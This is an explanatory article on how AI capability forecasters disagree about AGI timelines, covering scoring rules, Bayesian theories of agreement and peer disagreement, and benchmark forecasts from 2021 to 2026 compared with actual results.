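# How AI capability forecasters disagree, and what brings them to agree

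## What AI forecasters disagree about and how forecasts are judged

AI capability forecasters estimate what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and when. They give a date or a probability for a capability milestone, which is a stated level of performance such as a score on a standard test or the automation of coding. Governments use these forecasts to set policy, investors use them to decide where to invest, and AI companies use them to plan research. Informed people have given dates decades apart even after looking at the same evidence and reading each other's arguments.

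Two forecasts from 2026 illustrate how far apart forecasters are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring the median expert on a large standing panel put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

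These are different milestones. The panel defined AGI as a system on commercial sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A superhuman AI researcher has to do only one job. It exists once an AI company would rather have automated researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI, and a company could have one internally well before anyone sells AGI. The different definitions explain only part of the gap, however. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a milestone close to the panel's AGI, will arrive before 2028. The median panel expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel had answered about six months earlier, so newer evidence may explain some of the remaining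 difference.

### Who forecasts, and by what methods

AI researchers know the systems firsthand, and surveys have collected their estimates for years, but few of them have a track record of scored forecasts. Superforecasters have such a record, on short-run questions mostly about world events, but they are generalists who usually have no special knowledge of AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research institute RAND, that nobody knows which kind of expertise matters more for forecasting AGI.

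Leaders of AI companies see models before the public does, and some give very early dates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. The same companies invest on the basis of such dates, so the forecasts and the spending can reinforce each other without either confirming the other. Modelling groups, such as the AI Futures Project and the research organisation Epoch AI, make explicit calculations. Sites like Metaculus combine probabilities posted by their users. These crowd forecasts respond quickly to news, but a site needs a target it can check, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that the narrower target makes the dates earlier. Researchers also poll the general public, mostly for comparison. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of expert forecasters and finds none especially reliable, though every group has shortened its estimates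 in recent years.

Most of these forecasters use a mix of four methods. Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future, on the assumption that it will continue. An explicit model calculates a date from the quantities that are supposed to drive progress. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which estimated the human brain's computing capacity and projected when AI developers would have a comparable amount. Its median date was around 2050. Later analysts put newer trend data into similar models and got dates around 2030.

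A third method is to use base rates from past technologies. Electrification is a common example, because American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. That history is much more relevant to how fast a technology changes the economy than to how fast the technology itself improves. Software also spreads faster than electrical wiring. The fourth method is unaided judgment, in which an expert considers the question and names a year.

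Judgment also affects the other three. The AI Futures Project's model uses an estimate of how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it could replace a company's programmers. One of the group's forecasters cut that estimate from three years to one year after seeing a new AI model, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). When Epoch AI combined a set of published timelines, its staff weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be right, and each set of judgment-based forecasts by how well calibrated they thought the forecasters were.

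### Benchmarks and time horizons

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare AI systems and track progress from year to year. RE-Bench is typical of the ones that matter for AI research. It consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, including fine-tuning an old language model, GPT-2. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built it and scaled the scores so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a baseline set by human experts, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains.

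Benchmarks become saturated as AI systems improve, meaning that they no longer separate the best systems. When MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and after that many leading models scored within a few points of each other. Scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training data, which makes a system look more able than it is.

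METR's time horizon is an attempt at a measure with a higher ceiling. METR runs an AI on software tasks with known completion times for skilled people, then estimates the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A stricter version uses an 80% success rate, and in May 2026 METR estimated that horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is how long the tasks would take a person, and the AI's own running time may be quite different. From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

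Because the measure is a number, researchers can ask different groups the same question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some forecasters start from different priors, the probabilities they give claims before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Many people at the leading companies already believed that larger versions of current systems would be enough for AGI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, holds that language models lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan, so AGI will require something else first. When a new model gets a high benchmark score, both camps may raise their probability of early AGI and still be far apart because they started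 far apart. Priors also limited how much Biological Anchors changed some readers' views. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity span orders of magnitude, and readers who already had a firm view of that number had little reason to change it.

Different methods can give different dates even when the forecasters and the milestone are the same. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched a recent estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. Extending the trend in the speedup that AI company staff report from using AI gave mid-2028. The choice of curve matters as much as the choice of data. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) noted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about whether the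 time-horizon trend will bend upwards, and that this alone can produce "vastly different predictions".

Disagreements over definitions are easier to resolve, at least in principle, but the choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116. A reader who saw only one of those dates could misjudge what the field believed.

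Forecasters also disagree about how far to trust the evidence. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year but disagree about how much those scores show. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards AGI. Forecasters' trust in the source of the evidence matters too. Many moved their dates earlier in November 2026, after METR reported on the pace of research inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing that pace themselves for months. The forecasters who changed their dates in November had presumably been giving the companies' own accounts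 less weight.

In practice the four are hard to separate, and clarifying definitions does not resolve the others. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### How to score a forecast

A date like 2050 summarizes a spread of probabilities. The median panel expert gave an 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that it comes by 2050. That implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhat later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the panel, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

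Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question. Good criteria leave little to argue about. For example, one question in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) was about the best normalised score on the original seven RE-Bench tasks by 31 December 2025. The panel's AGI question is more subjective because it resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. Forecasters therefore have to predict both the technology and the other panelists' opinions.

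Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about seven in ten of the events they call 70% likely occur. Calibration is necessary for good forecasting but far from sufficient. If ten of twenty questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ten. Another forecaster might say 90% on ten of the questions, nine of which turn out "yes", and 10% on the other ten, one of which does. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated and far more useful.

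The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, and lower is better. Averaged over the twenty questions, the first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.09. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In this form, lower is again better. The table gives both scores for a single yes-or-no question.

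| Stated probability of "yes" | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if yes | Logarithmic, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize overconfidence differently. The Brier score never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic score grows without limit as a forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong answer. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of "yes" is q but reports p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

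Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports Brier scores from a running comparison of human and AI forecasters. In spring 2026, superforecasters scored about 0.039 on questions drawn from prediction markets, and the best AI scored 0.059. Always putting 80% on the right answer would give a score of 0.04, and always putting 76% on it would give just under 0.06. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in the result.

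### Judging long-run skill from short-run records

Scoring a forecast this way requires an outcome, and AGI is a single event that hasn't happened yet, so no one has had a forecast of it scored. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, argued that this alone should make experts' predicted dates poor. Research on expertise finds that experts do well when they get quick feedback on repeated, predictable tasks, whereas someone who names a year for human-level AI usually gets no feedback.

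Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. Expert predictions often differed by fifty years. Both experts and non-experts favoured dates 15 to 25 years ahead, as had the people whose predictions had already failed. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and this conclusion became a standard citation for the view that AI researchers have no special knowledge of timelines.

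The comparison rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for experts. The column behind the result recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or an argument, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions were for dates more than 75 years ahead. The groups did differ, but the data were limited and the difference doesn't show which group predicted more accurately. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their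 review and then checked it, still repeat the original claim without the correction.

Because there are no AGI outcomes to check forecasts against, researchers have tried to infer long-run skill from shorter-term questions, which has told them little so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and domain experts on subjects from AI to nuclear war. Once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, the institute compared each person's accuracy with their views on risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is only indirect evidence about forecasts of AGI dates, because the test concerned beliefs about catastrophe and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

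AI Digest's survey for 2025 comes closer, with 421 respondents forecasting benchmark scores, company revenue and other AI outcomes a year ahead. Epoch AI found that those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The case of Lifland and Erdil suggests how this could happen. If two people expect similar benchmark scores next year but disagree about what the scores mean, that year's results cannot show which of them is right about AGI.

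A few questions of that sort have not yet resolved. One from the 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

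## When rational forecasters should agree: the theory

No outcome can yet show who is right about the date of AGI. Until it arrives, only each other's opinions or new evidence can bring forecasters to agree. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have worked out when either should be enough. Most of their results concern idealized Bayesians, who start with a probability called a prior and, when they learn something, use the rules of probability to revise it into a posterior. No forecaster works exactly like this, but the results show which assumptions agreement depends on, and so where to look when two forecasters fail to agree.

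### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. They may have seen quite different evidence, and neither has to reveal any of it.

Common knowledge is a demanding condition. Both people must know both estimates, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

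To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that Alice's estimate is 70% and Bob's is 40%. Then there is some set of possible situations, P, that both know they are in, and everywhere in P Alice's evidence would lead her to 70% and Bob's would lead him to 40%. Alice's possible observations divide P into separate pieces. The event has a 70% chance in every piece, so it has a 70% chance in P as a whole. The same reasoning about Bob's evidence gives 40% for P as a whole. But Alice and Bob share a prior, which gives the event only one probability in P, so their estimates cannot differ.

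Knowing each other's estimates isn't enough to make two people agree. Aumann showed this with an example equivalent to drawing a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely. Alice and Bob each estimate the chance that the number is 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether it is in the lower or upper half, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. Suppose the number is 1. Alice's estimate is 1/2, and Bob's is 1/3 because he has ruled out 4. Each can work out the other's estimate without hearing it, yet they disagree. This is possible because Bob thinks the number may be 3, in which case Alice would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

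Alice and Bob agree once they share their estimates. Bob announces 1/3, which makes it public that the number isn't 4. If the number were 3, Alice would now know that and lower her estimate to 0. Instead she repeats 1/2, so Bob rules out 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

### How much conversation agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people who take turns announcing and revising their estimates will agree after finitely many rounds, provided they share a prior and there are only finitely many things each might have learned. But for any number of rounds n, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 rounds and then agree in round n. So people who keep repeating conflicting estimates aren't necessarily being irrational.

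Agreement can take several rounds partly because people can't tell from an estimate how much evidence is behind it. In Aumann's illustration, a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at the start. One person tosses it once and gets heads, so their probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. Another tosses it once and gets tails, so theirs is 1/3. If they know that each had one toss, they can infer each other's results, and both move to 1/2. But someone who got three heads in four tosses would also be at 2/3. When neither knows how many tosses the other had, each may reasonably give more weight to their own, and they need further rounds to close the gap. Similarly, a forecaster who hears only that a colleague expects AGI in 2050 can't tell how much evidence is behind that date.

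*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two people with a common prior can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each person knows. Coming within 25 percentage points with 75% probability takes at most 64 messages, and coming within 10 points with 90% probability takes at most 1,000. Before finding this limit, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suspected that the necessary conversations might be absurdly long, which would have explained why honest people disagree.

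The proof tracks the average of the squared estimates. As people learn, their estimates spread out towards 0 and 1, which raises this average. While a gap larger than ε remains with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so disagreement must fall below this level within 1/(δε²) messages. Doing the calculations is much harder than exchanging the messages. Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power needs more than 2^36,864 steps even for very loose agreement, although he expected that others could improve on it.

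Real arguments don't work this way. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob gives a 5% chance to useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that her estimate is 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Most people in Alice's position would be pleased to get Bob to 15%. The 2022 tournament that paid forecasters to persuade each other looks like a clear violation of the theorem.

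Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo and colleagues (2021) give an example in which Alice and Bob each see the result of their own fair coin toss and want to know whether the two results differ. Each says 50%, so they agree at once and neither revises, though together they have enough information to answer with certainty. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy when the two people's information overlaps in such a way that each piece is less useful to someone who already has the other.

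Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that cases like the two coins are rare in a mathematical sense. Usually each possible body of evidence leads to a slightly different estimate, so an exact estimate reveals the evidence behind it. This helps little in practice because human forecasters round their numbers, which can hide those slight differences.

### People who start from different priors

Aumann recognized that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree, and that this might count against the assumption of a common prior. But they may instead disagree because one respects the other's intelligence yet suspects them of a systematic bias, such as ignoring unwelcome information.

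Aaronson lists more of these everyday explanations. People understand the same words differently, weigh the same evidence by different standards, argue for sport, or don't say what they really think. A truly common prior would rule out several of these, because people who shared it would assign the same probabilities to every reading of an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing the evidence. The length of the conversation isn't the obstacle either, so Aaronson concludes that the main remaining question is where different priors come from.

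Economists disagree about whether rational people can have different priors. John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that preferences are personal but not that probabilities are.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, allows people to have different priors, but requires each person's prior to be consistent with their beliefs about how they came by it, for example through genes or upbringing. Your prior should be what you would believe if you started with only your views about how people get their priors, and then learned which priors you and everyone else had been given. So if your prior for an event differs from someone else's, you are committed to the awkward view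 that the event would have been more or less likely had the two of you swapped priors.

Two astronomers with the same data may disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each has to believe that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in circumstances where a finite universe really was more likely, and that the other's prior is not tied to the truth in this way, so neither can attribute the difference to chance. Ordinary explanations of why people differ don't support such a belief. If there were a gene for optimism, siblings would inherit it at random, and no one would be more likely to get it in a world where optimism was justified. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who attributes their early AGI date to a lifelong enthusiasm for technology, and not to anything they learned, has no good reason to keep that date.

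The weak point is the consistency requirement. A critic can reply that people can only judge the origins of their priors by using beliefs they already have, so no one's starting point is fully justified. Hanson's argument also doesn't show which of two forecasters should change their forecast, though it does suggest asking why each thinks their own starting point is the better guide.

### How shared evidence can bring them together

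People with different priors can still converge if they see the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central result in 1962. If two people watch the same stream of data, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, both can be certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will become arbitrarily close. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums this up by saying that rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree given enough common data.

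QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates merging with a simulated coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic starts with an 11% probability of heads on the next toss, and an optimist starts with 89%. In this model, the gap between them after n tosses is 7/(n + 9), whatever the results. It is still 37 percentage points after 10 tosses, about 6 after 100 and about 1 after 600. AI forecasters get nowhere near 600 comparable results. Under the theorem, agreement is guaranteed in the long run, but there is no limit on how long it takes, so two forecasters may run out of time before they agree.

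The speed depends on how far apart people start and how strong each piece of evidence is. To measure strength, Bayesians use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

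new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose forecaster A gives an 80% probability to fast AI progress over the next decade, and forecaster B gives 10%. They then see a series of high benchmark scores. Both think each score is three times as likely if progress will be fast as if it will be slow, and both treat the scores as independent given either speed. After three scores, each has multiplied their odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A's odds go from 4 to 108, a probability of 99%. B's go from 1/9 to 3, or 75%. The gap has shrunk from 70 percentage points to 24, and two more high scores would bring it below 4.

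A's odds are still 36 times B's, as they were at the start, because shared evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same number. The probabilities converge only because both are approaching 100%. Repeated multiplication also makes a very low prior less of an obstacle than it seems. B needs four results to reach 90%, and a forecaster who started at 1% would need only seven, although one who started at exactly zero would stay there whatever the evidence.

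Now suppose B suspects that AI companies are gaming the tests, for example by training their models on similar questions. B therefore thinks a high score is only 1.1 times as likely if progress will be fast as if it won't, while A still thinks it is 3 times as likely.

| Results seen | A, ratio 3 | B, ratio 3 | B, ratio 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 92.3% | 25% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 50% | 11.9% |
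| 3 | 99.1% | 75% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 90% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 96.4% | 15.2% |

After five results, A is at 99.9% and B is at 15%. The gap has grown from 70 points to about 85, although both have seen the same data, updated correctly and moved in the same direction. B would need 24 high scores in a row to go above 50%. More results of the same kind would settle this dispute slowly, so A and B would do better to find out whether the companies are gaming the tests.

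### When people are unsure how to read the evidence

B's suspicion is an example of a general problem. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) studied people who see the same signals but are not quite sure what the signals mean. In the standard model, everyone knows how often each signal appears if a hypothesis is true and how often if it is false, so with enough data they can work out which is the case. If they are unsure about those frequencies, the same long-run pattern can fit either hypothesis, and people with different priors may explain it differently forever.

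This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, whose theorem concerns predictions about future data. The people in the newer model do come to agree on those predictions, but they can still disagree about the underlying fact the data were supposed to reveal. Lifland and Erdil disagree in this way about what benchmark scores mean for AGI.

Even a small doubt can keep people from agreeing. For every version of the standard model, Acemoglu and colleagues construct cases in which the uncertainty shrinks almost to nothing but substantial disagreement remains. Each person is almost certain that they will learn the truth, and almost certain that the two of them will still disagree. In the main example, disagreement can persist if the probability people give to frequencies far from the ones they expected falls off slowly, as in a log-normal distribution, but it disappears if that probability falls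 off fast, as in a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that two people's opinions can come close together and stay close for a long time before moving apart again, as finer details of the data begin to matter, so forecasters whose views have converged for a few years may still diverge later.

Extra evidence for a claim can weaken the case for it. Nuclear residue at one site in a country is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites is close to proof. But if inspectors find it everywhere they look, they should wonder whether their instruments work. Similarly, a long run of near-perfect scores may make a sceptic doubt the benchmarks.

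In the example of A and B, applying a ratio of 1.1 to every result assumes that each score is a separate piece of weak evidence, but gaming would probably affect all the tests together. Suppose B thinks there is an 86% chance that the companies are gaming every test, and that gamed tests produce high scores just as often as fast progress would. The first high score still has a ratio of about 1.1. Later scores have less effect, because each one also makes B more confident that, if progress is slow, the tests are gamed. However many high scores B sees, B's probability of fast progress never rises above about 11.4%. If B thought the chance of gaming was only 1%, the ceiling would be about 92%. An audit of the tests could raise the ceiling.

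People's priors can also affect how they read the evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an economist who believes peer effects (the influence people have on those around them) are small. When a study finds a large effect, that economist is more likely to think the data or methods are unreliable. Someone who doubts AGI is near may likewise be quicker to distrust a benchmark result that suggests rapid progress. So two forecasters may disagree about the evidence partly because their priors differ.

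### Whether to move towards an equally good judge

Philosophers have asked a more practical question, which is how far you should change your view when you and an epistemic peer reach opposite conclusions. An epistemic peer is someone who has the same evidence as you and whom you consider as good as you are at judging the sort of claim in question.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which you should treat your peer's conclusion as just as likely to be right as your own. His main argument is that the alternative has an absurd consequence. If you decided after every disagreement that your peer had probably made the mistake, you would eventually conclude, without having checked any answers, that you were the better judge.

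The view also has unwelcome consequences. On controversial subjects, well-informed people hold many different positions, so giving them all equal weight seems to mean having almost no opinions. If you had 99 peers, your own careful study of a question would get only a hundredth of the weight. Elga replies that people in real controversies rarely count their opponents as peers, because they usually disagree about many connected questions too. A forecaster who expects AGI soon and one who expects it late probably also disagree about what benchmarks measure and which past forecasts were good, so each has some reason to doubt the other's judgment. But those reasons come from the same dispute, so it isn't obvious that they should count.

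Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects equal weight, the view that peers who disagree about a probability should split the difference, so that someone at 50% and a peer at 10% both move to 30%. Kelly accepts that equal weight fits simple cases. If your thermometer reads 68 degrees and an equally reliable one reads 72, you have no reason to favour yours. But suppose you are at 70%, your peer is slightly lower, and you both recognize that either estimate is a reasonable response to the evidence. Kelly sees no reason why either of you should have to change. Kelly instead defends the total evidence view, which holds that the right response depends on everything you know, including both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. A person who judged the original evidence well may therefore not have to move as far as one who judged it badly.

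A defender of the equal weight view can argue that both people must adjust their confidence because any body of evidence supports exactly one reasonable degree of confidence. Kelly points out that, for a Bayesian, this means there is only one rational prior. That claim is even stronger than Harsanyi's, and it leaves philosophers with much the same dispute as economists. The equal weight view also runs into a problem when applied to itself, since some of the philosophers who reject it are presumably peers of those who accept it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that a fully conciliatory view gives incoherent advice in this case, and recommends moving toward one's peers on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement.

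Equal weight would move both A, at 80%, and B, at 10%, to 45%. That assumes they are peers with the same evidence, and AI forecasters have trouble establishing either. A domain expert and a superforecaster, for example, can each reasonably claim to be the better judge. Splitting the difference can also be wrong when people have different evidence. If two people each toss Aumann's coin once and both get heads, each is at 2/3, and so is their average. Together they have seen two heads, which justifies 3/4.

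### Conditions for agreement

Two forecasters can have different priors and still expect to end up close together, provided that four conditions hold:

- They are answering a shared question. Both must be estimating the same event, with the same resolution criteria.
- They have a shared reading of the evidence. They should give roughly the same likelihood ratio to a new result, and preferably write it down before the result comes in. If one of them suspects the test or its source, more results may push them further apart.
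- There is enough evidence. It must be strong enough to overcome the distance between their priors, and it must arrive while the forecast still matters. No amount is enough for someone who has ruled a possibility out completely.
- They give honest and credible reports. Each has to state what they really believe, and the other has to trust that the estimate is sincere and not the product of bias. Otherwise neither can learn much from the other's number.

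## Benchmark forecasts checked against results, 2021 to 2026

Forecasters who disagree about the date of AGI can test some of their views against benchmark scores. A forecasting question about a benchmark specifies a score and a date, and it usually resolves within a year or two. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts and published how they turned out. Scores have mostly risen faster than forecasters expected, but the size of the error has varied widely, and some forecasts were too high.

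### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects. The two vision benchmarks were Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether it can classify pictures that someone has altered to fool it. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, shared among 60 to 70 people over four years. Entrants gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their ranges as well as their central forecasts.

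| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. Entrants expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought was surprisingly fast. Google's model Minerva reached 50.3% three years early, and Google published the result on the day the first round closed. If it had published a day later, the best score at the close would still have been about 7%, and the first-round forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. When progress comes in jumps, the outcome of a question with a single cut-off date can depend on the timing of one result.

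Better pay and better software would probably not have prevented the miss. The contest paid only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt's group had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a good track record, for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026 with no limit on the range. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast for 2026.

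Steinhardt then began making forecasts too. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) describes a one-hour session in which the research group forecast benchmark results for the following June. MATH scores had been rising by 2.9 percentage points a month and would have reached 85.1% at that rate. But on other benchmarks, early gains had usually been followed by slower ones, and progress at 60% of the earlier rate would give a score of 71%. The group also listed improvements that nobody had tried yet, and put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. The median forecast on Metaculus was 74%, so Steinhardt raised the group's forecast slightly towards it. Hypermind's median was 64.1%.

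In June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6% and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, achieved by GPT-4. Both were well within Steinhardt's ranges, at the 41st and 66th percentiles (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, even though combining the strengths of two existing models would have given about 74%.

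Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first by a small margin, followed in order by Steinhardt's own forecasts, the AI experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament, the tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. This is weak evidence about who forecasts best, because it covers only two benchmarks. The tournament had also asked about 2024, so Steinhardt judged its forecasts partly by how far they were from what Metaculus users believed in 2023. The first year's miss changed some people's thinking, and one tournament participant cited it as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The 2021 forecasts for later years were still far too low, and by 2025 leading models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

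### The AI Digest surveys

AI Digest ran its survey on 2025 between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and recruited respondents mostly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so as a group they expected faster progress than most experts did. The table, based on figures from Epoch AI, compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

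| Question | Known when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
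| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than Hypermind's in 2021. The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where some respondents had expected companies to withhold high scores because skill at hacking would bring more scrutiny. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because AI Digest gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that even with the right figure, they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

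The FrontierMath median was nearly exact partly by luck. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. Combining the two groups gave roughly the right number. The reported score was also a little high, because 24% was OpenAI's own measurement and the highest score that Epoch AI later measured for o3 was 18.7%.

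Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. The result fell within 87% of these ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and only 58% for revenue. So respondents were a little underconfident on the first two benchmarks and badly overconfident about revenue.

Several forecasters known for early AGI dates did well. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three people at the project who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Daniel Kokotajlo, who came 41st, answered before o3 and ranked eighth among the 138 who did. But respondents with early dates did no better as a group, so these individual results are weak evidence about the dates. Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model, came third. Cotra reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence having guessed too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too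 low on revenue.

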